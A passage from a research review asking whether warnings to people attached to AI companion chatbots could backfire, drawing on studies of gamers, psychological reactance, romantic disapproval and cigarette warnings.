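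Other teams have mostly failed to reproduce this. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts one successful replication, six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people who read similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether an early failed replication was convincing, and Kahan argued that small samples of easily recruited volunteers could miss the effect.

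Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after checking with one of Kahan's co-authors that the panel was suitable. People who were better with numbers got the right answer more often, whether or not it suited their politics. However, participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, and the gap was still 8.1 points after the researchers accounted for what people already believed about the topic.

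In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) tested the role of reasoning more directly. Some participants had to judge arguments about climate change within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which limited how carefully they could think. Participants without these constraints gave judgments that fit their existing climate beliefs more closely, but their political party had no greater effect on those judgments.

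These results suggest that identity modestly affects how people read evidence, but that cleverer people are not especially prone to this. So there is no good reason to expect thoughtful attached users to resist a warning more than others.

### Four threats to people who play violent games

In *When the Shot Backfires*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2025) argue that research on violent games can threaten players in four ways. Warnings about AI companions could threaten users in similar ways.

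| What is threatened | Research on violent games | A warning about AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | It may lead to bans or age limits | It tells people to use the chatbot less |
| Consistency | It conflicts with years of harmless play | It says the chatbot harms people who feel better for using it |
| Self-image | It implies that the player is aggressive | It implies that the user is lonely or dependent |
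| Group | It makes gamers look bad | It makes people with AI companions look bad |

People who feel threatened by evidence can find fault with it, avoid more of it, or dismiss its source (source derogation). A fourth response, which Seetahul and Greitemeyer call psychological distancing, is the only one that counts as a backfire, because people move their own position further from the claim.

### The experiments on players' beliefs

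Seetahul and Greitemeyer ran two preregistered online experiments in 2023, each with 788 people. They asked how many days a week participants had played action, adventure and action-adventure games over the past five years, and added the three answers for a score from 0 to 21. The score measures heavy use, but not whether people thought of themselves as gamers or would have been upset to stop.

The researchers measured beliefs indirectly, because people who answer the same direct question twice can often guess what a study is about. Participants read six short scenarios about a typical player. Each gave the player's initial aggressiveness, how violent the game was and how long the player spent on it. Participants then estimated the player's aggressiveness afterwards. For each participant, Seetahul and Greitemeyer fitted the line

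Change in aggressiveness = β₀ + β₁ × (violent content × hours played) + error

A positive β₁ means the participant thinks violent games make players more aggressive, and a negative one means they think the games calm players down. Everyone did the task before and after reading the research, and the change in β₁ measures how much the research changed their view.

In the first experiment, participants read the abstracts of a real meta-analysis and a real single study. Random assignment gave 426 people abstracts reporting an increase in aggression and 362 people abstracts reporting no effect. Frequent players might have known of real flaws in the published research, so the second experiment used invented studies with identical methods and opposite conclusions. It also included an invented press article, with a headline that consisted of the question of whether violent games make people more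 aggressive and the answer yes or no.

Exposure made a clear difference to how people reacted. The standardised interaction between exposure and the conclusion people read was −0.31 in the first experiment and −0.32 in the second. Among people who read that the games increase aggression, the change in belief depended on the exposure score as follows:

| Change in belief after reading evidence of harm | First experiment | Second experiment |
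|---|---|---|
| Towards the evidence | Scores 0–6 | None |
| No significant change | Scores 7–15 | Scores 0–8 |
| Away from the evidence | Scores 16–21 | Scores 9–21 |

In Seetahul and Greitemeyer's second experiment, frequent players again moved away from the evidence, but even people who never played did not move significantly towards it. Their average belief in harm fell slightly, from 0.06 to 0.04. Seetahul and Greitemeyer nonetheless say that the experiment replicated all the main findings of the first.

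### Is the reversal real?

The scores at which the reversal begins come from a straight line fitted to everyone in the group. Suppose infrequent players accept the evidence, moderate players accept less of it, and frequent players ignore it. The true effect of the evidence would fall to zero as play became more frequent, then stay there. A straight line fitted to those data could continue below zero, making frequent players seem to move against the evidence when their views had not changed.

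Rough estimates suggest that the reversal does not depend on a handful of extreme players. In the first experiment, the average score was 6.56 with a standard deviation of 5.84, so a score of 16 is about 1.6 standard deviations above average. Perhaps 5% to 10% of people scored that high, or about 20 to 45 of the 426 who read the evidence of harm. In the second experiment, the threshold of 9 was only about half a standard deviation above average, so perhaps 100 of the 395 who read it scored above the threshold.

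Another analysis supports a real reversal. Seetahul and Greitemeyer grouped people in the first experiment by whether they thought the games increased aggression, reduced it or had little effect. The odds of thinking the games reduced aggression, rather than had little effect, rose by 25% with each extra point of exposure. If frequent players had merely ignored the evidence, they should not have been more likely to think the games reduced aggression. The analysis still assumes a smooth trend across all the scores, so it gives little indication of where the reversal starts, and the thresholds of 16 and 9 are too far apart to treat either as a dependable cut-off.

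The belief measure was also very noisy. Each score came from six answers, and people's scores before and after reading correlated at 0.11. Seetahul and Greitemeyer estimate that in the first experiment, 81% of people with the maximum exposure score moved away from the evidence, compared with 22% of those who never played. Many of these people could have moved in either direction by chance, but chance alone would not normally produce the same relationship with exposure in two separate samples.

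Neither experiment had a group that read nothing, so the nearest comparison is with players who read that the games have no effect. The most frequent players probably ended up less worried about violent games after reading that the games were harmful than after reading that they had no effect. In the first experiment, the published slopes imply that people with the maximum exposure score finished at about −0.07 after reading evidence of harm and 0.01 after reading evidence of no effect, and the figures for the second are similar.

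### Why players might reverse

Seetahul and Greitemeyer favour a defensive explanation, but they did not measure whether anyone felt threatened. They acknowledge that frequent players may reasonably trust years of experience over a few abstracts. The second experiment used invented studies, so differences in method cannot explain its result, but prior beliefs might, because frequent players believed less in harm before they read anything. In the first experiment, the two groups' prior beliefs did not differ significantly, but the measure was noisy and could easily have missed a difference.

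Players may also believe that violent games reduce aggression because of their own experience. Kersten and Greitemeyer (2022), in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, found that this belief was strongest among people who were in a better mood after playing, but was not significantly related to how aggressive they felt. Players seem to have noticed that they felt better and concluded that they were less aggressive. Research claiming the opposite could remind players of feeling better after a game, which might make them more confident that gaming helps even if they have no wish to defend gamers.

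This could easily happen with AI companions. A user who feels less lonely after a chat has good evidence of short-term relief, but may take it as proof that the chatbot is good for them in the long run. A warning about loneliness could remind them of the evenings when the companion helped.

In *The high score of bias*, another paper from 2025, Seetahul and Greitemeyer report that habitual players also rated researchers as less competent and less friendly when they disagreed with the conclusions, and were less interested in reading more research that found harm. Each paper reports two experiments with a total of 1,576 people, and both use the same kinds of material, so they probably describe the same participants. If so, the second paper adds to what we know about those players but does not independently confirm the reversal. The loss of interest matters for warnings because a user who dismisses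 one warning may stop reading later ones.

### Group identity and hostile comments

Nauroth and his colleagues measured identity directly, with statements such as "I am glad to be a gamer". They had previously found that people's identification with gamers was the best predictor of how they rated research on violent games, even after accounting for their beliefs about the games and how much they played. This is some of the clearest evidence that such ratings depend on more than experience with games. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* (Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2015) examined whether identity also affects what people do.

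Their first study reanalysed a German survey and included only 84 regular gamers. Those who identified strongly as gamers said they commented online more often if they thought the research showed harm, while those who identified weakly tended to say they commented less often. The two patterns differed significantly (p = 0.03), but neither was significant on its own. The survey didn't measure whether the comments were hostile.

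The second study was stronger. The researchers asked 655 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to help choose research for a new blog. Everyone read about one study that found harm and one that did not, and could like, dislike or comment on each. In their comments, 207 people were harsher on the study that found harm, 134 were harsher on the other one, and 314 favoured neither. For each extra point on the six-point identity scale, the odds of a comment bias against the study that found harm rose by about 17%. (The article prints an odds ratio of 1.12, but its coefficient and confidence interval imply 1.17.)

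People who identified strongly as gamers mostly criticized the study's methods, even though the researchers had paired methods with conclusions at random. The correlation between gamer identity and the number of these criticisms was only 0.16, so identity explained little of the variation in how often people made them.

### Does affirming people make them less hostile?

Self-affirmation theory predicts that people will accept a threatening message more readily if something else has just reassured them that they are good or capable. Nauroth and colleagues cite research in which people took criticism of their performance better after writing about a value that mattered to them, or after spending time on their own Facebook profile. They also cite work by David Sherman and others in which self-affirmation made people more accepting of threatening health messages. Reassuring people about a group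 they belong to may work too. Fans who identified strongly with a university sports team made fewer excuses for a defeat after writing about their university's values.

The third study by Nauroth and colleagues compared the two kinds of reassurance. In it, 459 people solved some easy anagrams and read a study that found violent games increase aggression. The researchers then told one group that they had personally scored above average on the anagrams, and another that gamers in general scored above average and non-players below. A control group got no feedback. Everyone could then comment on the study they had read.

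In the control group, each extra point on the measure of how strongly people identified as gamers raised the odds of a purely negative comment by 71%. After praise for gamers, the strength of that identity no longer made a significant difference. Personal praise made people less likely to post negative comments, however strongly they identified as gamers.

Nauroth and colleagues conclude that people write hostile comments mainly to defend the group, and that personal praise did not help strongly identified gamers in particular. However, their published coefficients imply that both kinds of praise worked about equally well for those gamers. The table gives the estimated chance of a purely negative comment, excluding people who wrote only positive ones. "Strongly" and "weakly" mean one standard deviation above and below the average identity score.

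| | No praise | Personal praise | Praise for gamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly identified gamers | 84% | 61% | 57% |
| Weakly identified gamers | 55% | 48% | 69% |

Praise for gamers may have made people who identified only weakly as gamers more critical, although that difference could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, praising the group would suit an audience of committed members but not one that also includes less committed members.

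Praise affected only how often people attacked the study in public. Neither kind changed how they rated the study, whether they liked or disliked it, or what their comments said. The praise may have come too late to do more, because people had already read the study. If a warning about AI companions drew fewer angry posts, that would not mean that more users believed it.

### What makes a defensive reaction more likely

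People seem more likely to defend an identity when they are personally involved in the issue. Seetahul and Greitemeyer discuss two earlier studies in which people shifted their views towards one-sided evidence. One covered subjects such as gun control and the death penalty, which may not have threatened the participants personally. The other concerned acupuncture, and its researchers excluded anyone who had received it in the past ten years, which probably removed the people most likely to resist the evidence.

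A group label also seems to matter, since identifying as a "gamer" predicted hostility even after accounting for how much people played. It is less clear whether users of AI companions have a comparable label to defend.

People are probably also more likely to defend an identity when a message implies something bad about them and when it comes from an outsider. The theory behind distancing predicts both, but none of these experiments varied the accusation or the source. If these predictions are right, reminding users that their companion is not human should provoke little defensiveness, because "you are talking to an AI" is not an insult. A risk warning that describes users as lonely or dependent is more likely to make them defensive, especially if it comes from researchers or officials who seem to look down on them.

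Tone may also matter. New Instruments' *The Fairest Test* describes an experiment that gave people counterarguments tailored to their own reasons for a deeply held view. Mild counterarguments made people less certain, while vitriolic ones pushed them further towards their original view. Official warnings are usually bland, so they may be less likely to backfire, but attached users may also hear about the risks from people who mock them.

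None of the gamer experiments measured whether people played more after reading that games are harmful. A player can decide that violent games are good for the temper and keep playing as much as before. Similarly, a user who rejects a warning about an AI companion might think better of it but not spend more time with it.

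## What is reactance, and what provokes it?

People sometimes resist a warning even when it doesn't insult them or any group they belong to, because they dislike feeling that someone else is deciding for them. Psychologists call this reactance, and it is a common reason for expecting people to cling to an AI companion when told to give it up. In experiments, forceful wording makes people angrier and more argumentative, but it seems to have only a small effect on what they then believe or intend. Most of these experiments compare a forceful message with a gentle one, so they can't show whether either is worse than no message.

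### Brehm's theory

The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) describe it in four steps in *Don't Tread on Me*. First, a person believes they are free to do something, meaning they know about the option and feel able to take it. Something then threatens or removes that freedom. The person enters an unpleasant state of arousal (the reactance itself), which motivates them to get the freedom back. Finally, they try to restore it.

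Suppose a man talks to his Replika companion every night, and his sister tells him to delete the app. He might talk to it for longer that evening, which researchers call a boomerang effect. He might decide that the companion matters to him more than he had realised. He might tell himself that his sister knows nothing about the companion, or encourage other users to keep theirs. Her demand would backfire if he chatted for longer or grew more attached. If he only thinks less of her, the demand has annoyed him without changing his behaviour.

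Reactance theory covers beliefs as well as actions. A notice that a companion "is unable to feel human emotion" requires no action from the user, but it could still provoke reactance in someone who wants to decide that for themselves.

Reactance also depends on people thinking they can still do something about the threat. Rosenberg and colleagues write that if people's efforts fail, their anger may give way to a sense of defeat resembling learned helplessness. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) describes research by Laurin and others in which people found reasons to accept restrictions that were certain to take effect, but reacted against ones that might not. Both responses were strongest when the restriction affected them personally. On this account, a bill that might restrict AI companions should make users angrier than a law already in force.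 A user whose companion has permanently changed overnight may be more likely to despair than to resist.

### What makes reactance stronger

Brehm predicted that people react more strongly when the threatened freedom is important to them. In a 1977 experiment described in the encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory*, researchers put one toy behind a barrier and left another within reach. Children were most likely to go for the toy behind the barrier when the barrier was high and the other toy was a different kind, and so a poor substitute. The theory also predicts more reactance when nothing else meets the same need, as is likely for an attached user with nobody else to talk to, but Rosenberg and colleagues note that researchers have hardly tested this prediction.

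The number of freedoms at stake should matter too. Someone who gives up an AI companion also loses the freedom to confide in it late at night and to spend the evening as they like. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, tested this prediction with 90 female students at Duke University. Each student thought that another student would choose which side they would both defend in an essay on whether the government should stop giving federal aid to church-run schools. The students then received a note, supposedly from the other student but in fact from the researchers, which always picked the side they already favoured.

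Students in the control group read a polite note, "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you." The rest read a blunt one, "I've decided we will both agree with this." (Students who opposed the statement got notes with "disagree" in place of "agree".) Some of those who got the blunt note expected the other student to decide only this essay, while others expected her to decide all five.

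| | Average change on a 31-point scale | Moved away from their original view |
|---|---|---|
| Polite note | +1.37 | 30% |
| Blunt note, one essay | −0.27 | 43% |
| Blunt note, five essays | −4.17 | 63% |

A positive number means that students became more committed to their original view. Those who expected to lose all five choices moved significantly away from that view, even though the note had told them to defend it. If this carries over to AI companions, ordering someone to cut down could make them less willing to do so, even if they had already been planning to.

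However, this was a small study of an issue that few of the students felt strongly about, and an earlier experiment by the same researchers had found no effect of expecting further notes. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one other early study that supported the prediction about the number of freedoms and one that did not, and they report little research since. Sensenig and Brehm thought that reactance usually weakens a message's influence without reversing it, because a message may contain good arguments or come from an expert.

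The third prediction, that more forceful threats provoke more reactance, has much better support. This is reassuring because the messages now in use are not very forceful. A notice that a chatbot is an AI contains no instruction, and a break prompt is usually a suggestion.

Repeated warnings could still add to the irritation. Siegel and Rosenberg have proposed a "reactive spiral", in which a person who is still angry about one threat becomes more sensitive to the next. A user who resents the first notice might resent the second more. But they also found that controlling messages provoked the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, controlling and supportive messages did not differ in the reactance they provoked. An attached user who already worries about losing their companion may therefore react less angrily than the importance of the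 bond would suggest.

### Measuring reactance

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so early researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. If people did the opposite of what a message asked, the researchers concluded that the message had provoked reactance. This made it hard to test whether reactance was the cause.

In 2005, the communication researchers Dillard and Shen proposed a way to measure reactance itself. They ran two studies, one using messages that urged people to floss and the other using messages that urged students to drink less. They asked participants how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel. Participants also wrote down whatever came to mind after reading it, and raters coded each thought as supportive, neutral or negative.

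Dillard and Shen then compared four models of how a threat to freedom leads people to reject advice. In the first three, the threat works through negative thoughts alone, through anger alone, or through both with separate effects. In the fourth, the intertwined model, anger and negative thoughts are two signs of a single underlying state. The intertwined model fitted best in both studies, and that state fully accounted for the threat's effect on people's attitudes and intentions. Rains compared five models in a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies, and the intertwined one again did best, according to *Applying reactance theory to study consumer responses to COVID restrictions*.

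If the model is right, a user who swears at a warning and one who calmly lists its flaws may be having much the same reaction. A study that recorded only angry replies would miss the second user.

Researchers also distinguish this momentary state from trait reactance, a lasting tendency to see threats to one's freedom and push back. They usually measure the trait with the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, and *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* lists its questions.

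| What researchers measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Trait reactance | "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me" |
| Trait reactance | "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted" |
| Perceived threat from a message | "The message tried to make a decision for me" |
| Momentary anger | How irritated the message made the person feel |
| Momentary negative thoughts | Objections the person writes down after reading |

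In a COVID-19 vaccination study cited by Rosenberg and colleagues, only people who scored high on trait reactance reported more reactance when a message described the vaccine as mandatory rather than voluntary. Some psychologists suspect that the scales for this trait mostly measure negative emotion. If they are right, unhappy people in a study of attached users might score high without being unusually protective of their freedom.

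The measure of the momentary state isn't specific to threats to freedom either. *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* reports that personal insults and poor arguments produce the same mix of anger and negative thoughts. People also resist messages because they are reluctant to change or afraid of being deceived, according to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*. An attached user who is furious about a warning may feel controlled, insulted or unconvinced. Gentler wording might help if the user feels controlled, but would do little for a warning with a weak argument. Researchers therefore need to ask separately whether people felt the message threatened their freedom.

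### Commands and suggestions

Most wording experiments compare controlling terms such as "must" and "should" with softer ones such as "could" and "consider". *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies published since 2005. Forceful wording correlated at 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts. Persuasion correlated at −0.23 with anger and −0.18 with negative thoughts.

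If forceful language affected persuasion only by making people angry, these figures would imply a correlation between forceful language and persuasion of about 0.21 × −0.23 = −0.05. That is equivalent to an effect size d of about −0.1, compared with roughly 0.4 for the effect of forceful wording on reactance. This rough estimate leaves out any other effect of wording on persuasion. It may also exaggerate how much anger reduces persuasion, because people who already disagree with advice are more likely to be angry about it. Still, it shows how a message can clearly annoy people but barely change what they decide.

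*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants, reached a similar conclusion. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but fairly weak, and results varied widely between experiments. Messages with more forceful features did not reliably seem more threatening, so deleting a single "must" or exclamation mark may achieve little.

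Forceful wording has occasionally affected behaviour. In a 1991 study by Bensley and Wu, students drank more alcohol after a forceful message against drinking than after a milder one. This is good evidence against forceful wording, but comparing two messages can't show whether either made students drink more than they would have with no message.

Someone who stays up late with an AI companion could be told, "You must stop talking to your AI companion after 10 p.m." The same advice could read, "You could try ending chats with your AI companion by 10 p.m., or keeping a few evenings a week free of them." The second version avoids the order and gives the user two ways to follow the advice. Offering a choice helped in *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (2015), an experiment with 814 people, and it helped most when the rest of the message was threatening.

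Another option is to end the message with a "restoration postscript", a reminder that the reader is free to choose, such as "The choice is yours; you're free to decide for yourself." Miller and colleagues found in 2007 that this made a health message seem less threatening. But Rosenberg and colleagues warn that it can fail, or even do harm, when the message is already gentle, and that a very short postscript may not work. Perhaps readers who felt no pressure start to wonder why they are being reassured. So "The choice is yours" would probably help more after the order to stop at 10 p.m. than after the suggestion.

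The evidence is less clear on whether a message should describe the benefits of following advice or the downsides of ignoring it. In the experiment with 814 people, describing the downsides increased reactance and describing the benefits reduced it. The 2025 meta-analysis found no significant difference between the two, although only six studies had compared them.

Where a threat appears in a message may affect how long people resist the message. Steindl and colleagues describe an experiment by Silvia in which a threat at the start led people to argue against the message, doubt its source, and keep disagreeing. When the threat came at the end, people disagreed immediately, but their disagreement faded. If a warning about AI companions has to include an instruction, it may be better to give the reasons first.

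### When the advice comes from a chatbot

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested three ways for a chatbot to talk people out of an unwise plan. They asked 158 Americans to imagine being about to do something such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and to tell the chatbot about it. The direct version replied with an order, such as "You should not buy a new larger television." The polite version made a suggestion. The third version let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself, with "um" and "I mean". Each person used one version in two scenarios and rated it on scales from 1 to 7.

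| | Direct | Polite | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers describing a plan to change | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Answers describing no intention to change | 52% | 27% | 40% |

The polite chatbot was clearly the most persuasive, although some people found it bland or patronising. Even the direct one made few people very angry, since its average score was well below the midpoint of the scale. But a few participants described something like a boomerang effect. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", while admitting the algorithm was right. Another was simply distressed, saying the version with slips had upset them so much that they would probably not eat.

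The researchers told the direct chatbot that it need not give reasons, while the others were free to explain themselves, so some of the difference may come from the explanations. They also counted each person's two answers as if they came from different people. This probably matters little for the main result, because the difference in intentions would remain significant (p ≈ 0.04) even if the second answer added no information.

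The findings are harder to apply to attached users. Participants imagined a single decision, and in scenarios such as the one about diet, they had already resolved to follow the advice. The chatbot was therefore holding them to their own goal, whereas many attached users don't want to cut down. None of the participants had a bond with the chatbot, and the study had no comparison group that received no advice.

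A user's bond with a companion might matter if the companion delivers the warning itself. Steindl and colleagues describe experiments on energy saving in which controlling advice provoked more reactance when it came with a picture or film of a robot than as text alone. Cox and colleagues cite a study of dietary advice that found the opposite, with commands provoking more reactance in plain text than from a robot. Neither used a machine that people had known for months, so it remains unclear whether users would take a companion's warning as a friend's concern or as a betrayal.

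### Disapproved romances

Romantic relationships offer a closer comparison than burgers or flossing. In 1972, Richard Driscoll, Keith Davis and Milton Lipetz surveyed 140 couples in Colorado twice, six to ten months apart. Couples who reported more interference from parents tended to report more love, and when interference increased, love tended to increase too. The researchers called this the Romeo and Juliet effect, and it seems to be what reactance theory predicts.

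But the survey could not show that interference caused the love. Parents may have interfered more because a relationship was getting serious. Couples who had split up under pressure were also missing from the sample, so those who remained despite a lot of interference may have been unusually devoted from the start.

The finding also failed to replicate. Colleen Sinclair, Kristina Hood and Brittany Wright repeated the study in 2014 with about 400 people, using the original questions as well as newer ones. People whose parents disapproved or interfered more tended to report less love, trust and commitment. Most other research on couples also finds that relationships tend to be stronger when family and friends approve of them.

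In work published in 2015 on who resists disapproval of a romantic partner, Sinclair and other colleagues distinguished people who like to defy others from people who want to make their own decisions. Disapproval generally made a partner less appealing. People who wanted to make their own decisions gave it less weight, but that is different from doing the opposite of what others advise. The researchers found little sign that disapproval usually strengthens love.

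This suggests that disapproval from friends and relatives will not usually drive a user closer to a chatbot. Many users may already have doubts that the disapproval reinforces, while others will ignore it. The research is a better guide to how users respond to a relative's objection than to an on-screen warning, because people care what their family thinks and have to keep seeing them.

The comparison is weaker in other ways too. Family disapproval can eventually drive a human partner away, but a chatbot won't leave because of it. A user can also avoid the disapproval by keeping the companion secret, which is much easier than hiding a boyfriend. And someone in a disapproved romance usually has other people to turn to if it ends, while an attached user who loses the companion may have nobody, however little they resented the advice to give it up.

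## Have health warnings backfired on heavy users of other products?

The best evidence on whether irritating warnings make people do more of what they warn against comes from cigarettes, because governments have put warnings on packs for decades and researchers have tracked what smokers did next. The warnings do irritate smokers, but in a large randomised trial, smokers who got the more irritating warnings tried to quit more often. Most apparent backfires come from studies that used small samples, measured intentions without checking behaviour, or relied on surveys that can't establish cause. However, smokers differ from attached users in several ways, some of which make a backfire more likely with AI companions.

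### Pictures on smokers' own packs

Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, recruited 2,149 adult smokers in North Carolina and California, about 80% of whom smoked every day. The smokers brought in their cigarettes each week for four weeks, and staff stuck labels on the packs. Half the smokers, chosen at random, got a warning that showed a picture of the harm and covered the top half of the pack's front and back. The others got one of the text warnings that American packs already carried on the side. Someone who smoked a pack a day might see the label about 600 times in a month, which is closer to ordinary life than seeing a warning once on a screen.

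| | Text warning | Picture warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to quit for at least a day | 34% | 40% |
| Had not smoked in the final week | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Conversations about the warning in the past week | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The odds of a quit attempt were 29% higher with the pictures (95% confidence interval 9% to 54%). The effect did not differ significantly between heavy and lighter smokers, but Brewer and colleagues designed the trial to detect an average effect, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The pictures don't seem to have made people leave the study, since about 12% of each group dropped out.

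Participants reported their own quit attempts, and people who volunteer for such a trial may be unusually interested in quitting. The trial also compared two kinds of warning, so it can't show how either compares with no warning. But American smokers had seen the text warnings since 1985, and many had probably stopped noticing them.

Earlier experiments had suggested the same. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis by the same research group, found that pictures did better than text on 12 of 17 outcomes, including intentions to quit. But according to Brewer and colleagues, only one of those experiments had measured smoking itself, and it had 56 smokers.

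### What reactance did in the trial

The pictures did provoke reactance. *Negative affect, message reactance and perceived risk* (Hall, Sheeran and colleagues, 2018) reports that smokers in the trial rated how overblown, manipulative and annoying they found the warning, and how scared, regretful, on edge, disgusted and sad it made them feel. Hall and colleagues then estimated how much each reaction contributed to smokers' intentions to quit four weeks later. The last column of the table is the product of the other two, and all the figures are in standardised units.

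| Reaction | Effect of the picture on the reaction | Link between the reaction and intention to quit | Contribution to intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, regret, disgust and sadness | 0.40 | 0.41 | +0.16 |
| Reactance | 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.04 |

On these figures, reactance offset about a quarter of the effect of the unpleasant emotions. Hall and colleagues conclude that rejecting a warning just because it provokes reactance would be unwise, and that the best warnings may provoke strong reactions of every kind.

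The researchers randomised the pictures but not the reactions, so the third column shows only an association. The reactance measure also included agreement that the warning was "overblown". A smoker who thinks a warning exaggerates has less reason to quit, whether or not they feel pressured. Some of the −0.04 may therefore reflect disbelief.

The larger figure is more troubling for attached users, because the pictures seem to have worked largely by upsetting people. Quitting cigarettes is worth a few unpleasant weeks, but the benefit of giving up an AI companion is much less certain, and the user may have nobody to turn to while upset. A warning could work on attached users as the pictures did on smokers and still leave some of them worse off.

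### Angry smokers who later tried to quit

Cho, Thrasher and colleagues (2016), in *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?*, looked at behaviour over a longer period. They surveyed 4,072 smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States every four months, collecting 7,459 observations. The smokers looked at the warnings then on packs in their own country and rated from 1 to 7 how angry, annoyed and irritated they felt. At the next survey, they reported whether they had tried to quit.

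The smokers who had been angrier were slightly more likely to have tried to quit. Cho and colleagues found that each extra point of anger went with 3% higher odds of a quit attempt, after adjusting for age, income, nicotine dependence, recent quit attempts, plans to quit and other differences. Overall, 45% of smokers tried to quit. If a smoker at the bottom of the anger scale had a 45% chance of trying, one extra point would go with a chance of about 46%, and the top of the scale with about 49%.

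Cho and colleagues ran four versions of the analysis. In the two that also took account of whether smokers avoided the warnings, or had skipped a cigarette because of them, this small association fell to 1% and was no longer statistically significant.

The survey can't show that anger helped anyone quit. Suppose a smoker's father has just been diagnosed with lung cancer. She reads the warnings more closely than before, hates being reminded, and tries to quit. Her worry about cancer explains both her anger at the warnings and her attempt to quit. The researchers adjusted for whether smokers planned to quit, but a yes-or-no question about plans only partly measures how worried someone is.

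Worry could also hide a harmful effect. If anger slightly discouraged people from quitting, but the angriest smokers were also the most worried, the survey could still show that angry smokers quit more. This could explain why the survey and the trial differ, since smokers with more reactance in the trial were less intent on quitting. The difference may also come from how the studies measured reactance. Hall and colleagues included whether smokers thought the warnings were exaggerated, which Cho and colleagues did not. Cho and colleagues got similar results whether they counted only anger or also a sense of being manipulated. Neither study suggests that reactance made much difference either way.

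Smokers who avoided the warnings, for instance by covering them up or using a cigarette case, had 63% higher odds of later trying to quit. Again, worry probably explains much of this. Still, an attached user may dismiss a notice as fast as possible because the message bothers them, so a company that counts dismissals as failures could be misreading its data.

### Smokers who doubt they can quit

Many psychologists expect frightening messages to backfire on people with low self-efficacy, meaning those who don't believe they can do what the message asks. Someone who thinks they can't quit sees no way to reduce the danger, so they may calm their fear by deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

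Romer, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Desire versus Efficacy in Smokers' Paradoxical Reactions to Pictorial Health Warnings*, proposed a different explanation that doesn't require anyone to reject the warning. They wrote it as an equation:

Intention to quit = (confidence in quitting × desire to quit) − (confidence in smoking × desire to smoke)

A warning increases the desire to quit and reduces the desire to smoke. If it changes each by an amount w, the intention to quit changes by w × (confidence in quitting + confidence in smoking). If confidence in smoking is 0.5, the intention to quit rises by 1.5w for a smoker whose confidence in quitting is 1. It falls by 0.5w for a smoker whose confidence in quitting is −1, even though the warning has made them want to quit more.

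This model predicts a backfire only if confidence can fall below zero. If the least confident smokers scored 0, the same equation would predict that warnings help them less than they help other smokers, but never weaken their intention to quit. It isn't obvious why believing "I can't quit" should make a stronger wish to quit weaken that intention rather than leave it unchanged.

To test the model, Romer and colleagues randomly assigned 3,297 smokers to see one image of a cigarette pack with a text warning on the side, a picture and text on the front, or a picture with a longer explanation. The smokers then rated how likely they were to try to quit within 30 days, from 1 to 4. Stronger warnings had better effects on smokers who were more confident that they could quit (p = 0.006 for the interaction between warning strength and self-efficacy). Romer and colleagues report that the less confident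 64% either did not change or became somewhat less intent on quitting, which they call a boomerang effect.

Their published coefficients suggest that "did not change" is the better description. If E is a smoker's self-efficacy score, from −1.75 to 1.75, the effect of each step up in warning strength on intention is

0.019 + 0.053 × E + 0.028 × E²

| Self-efficacy score | Change in intention to quit |
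|---|---|
| −1.75 (lowest) | +0.012 |
| −0.95 (where the effect is worst) | −0.006 |
| 0 | +0.019 |
| 1.75 (highest) | +0.198 |

The largest fall anywhere on the scale is about 3% of the largest gain. The significant interaction shows that confident smokers gained more, not that doubtful smokers lost anything. The study covered only one viewing and compared stronger warnings with a text warning, not a blank pack. Cho and colleagues followed smokers for longer and found no sign that the relationship between anger and quitting differed among people with low self-efficacy.

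But stronger warnings made smoking less appealing to people however confident they were that they could quit. The least confident smokers found the thought of a cigarette more unpleasant but were no more likely to plan to quit. Something similar could easily happen to an attached user who has nobody else to talk to. A warning might make the chats somewhat less comforting while leaving the user just as dependent on them.

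### Did young adults respond defensively?

Blanton, Snyder and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Graphic Cigarette Warnings on Smoking Intentions in Young Adults*, tested whether young people respond to warnings adaptively, by becoming less inclined to smoke, or defensively, by becoming more inclined. Unlike the other experiments, theirs included a group that saw no warning labels. They randomly assigned 1,169 Americans aged 18 to 24 either to look at nine graphic warnings or just to read that the government planned to introduce them.

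The warnings helped occasional smokers, meaning those who had smoked on some but not all of the past 30 days. Those who had smoked fewer than 100 cigarettes in their lives became less willing to smoke, and those who had smoked more became more eager to quit. The warnings did not significantly backfire in any group. People who scored high on trait reactance, self-esteem or thrill-seeking did not respond differently from others, although earlier research had linked all three traits to defensive reactions.

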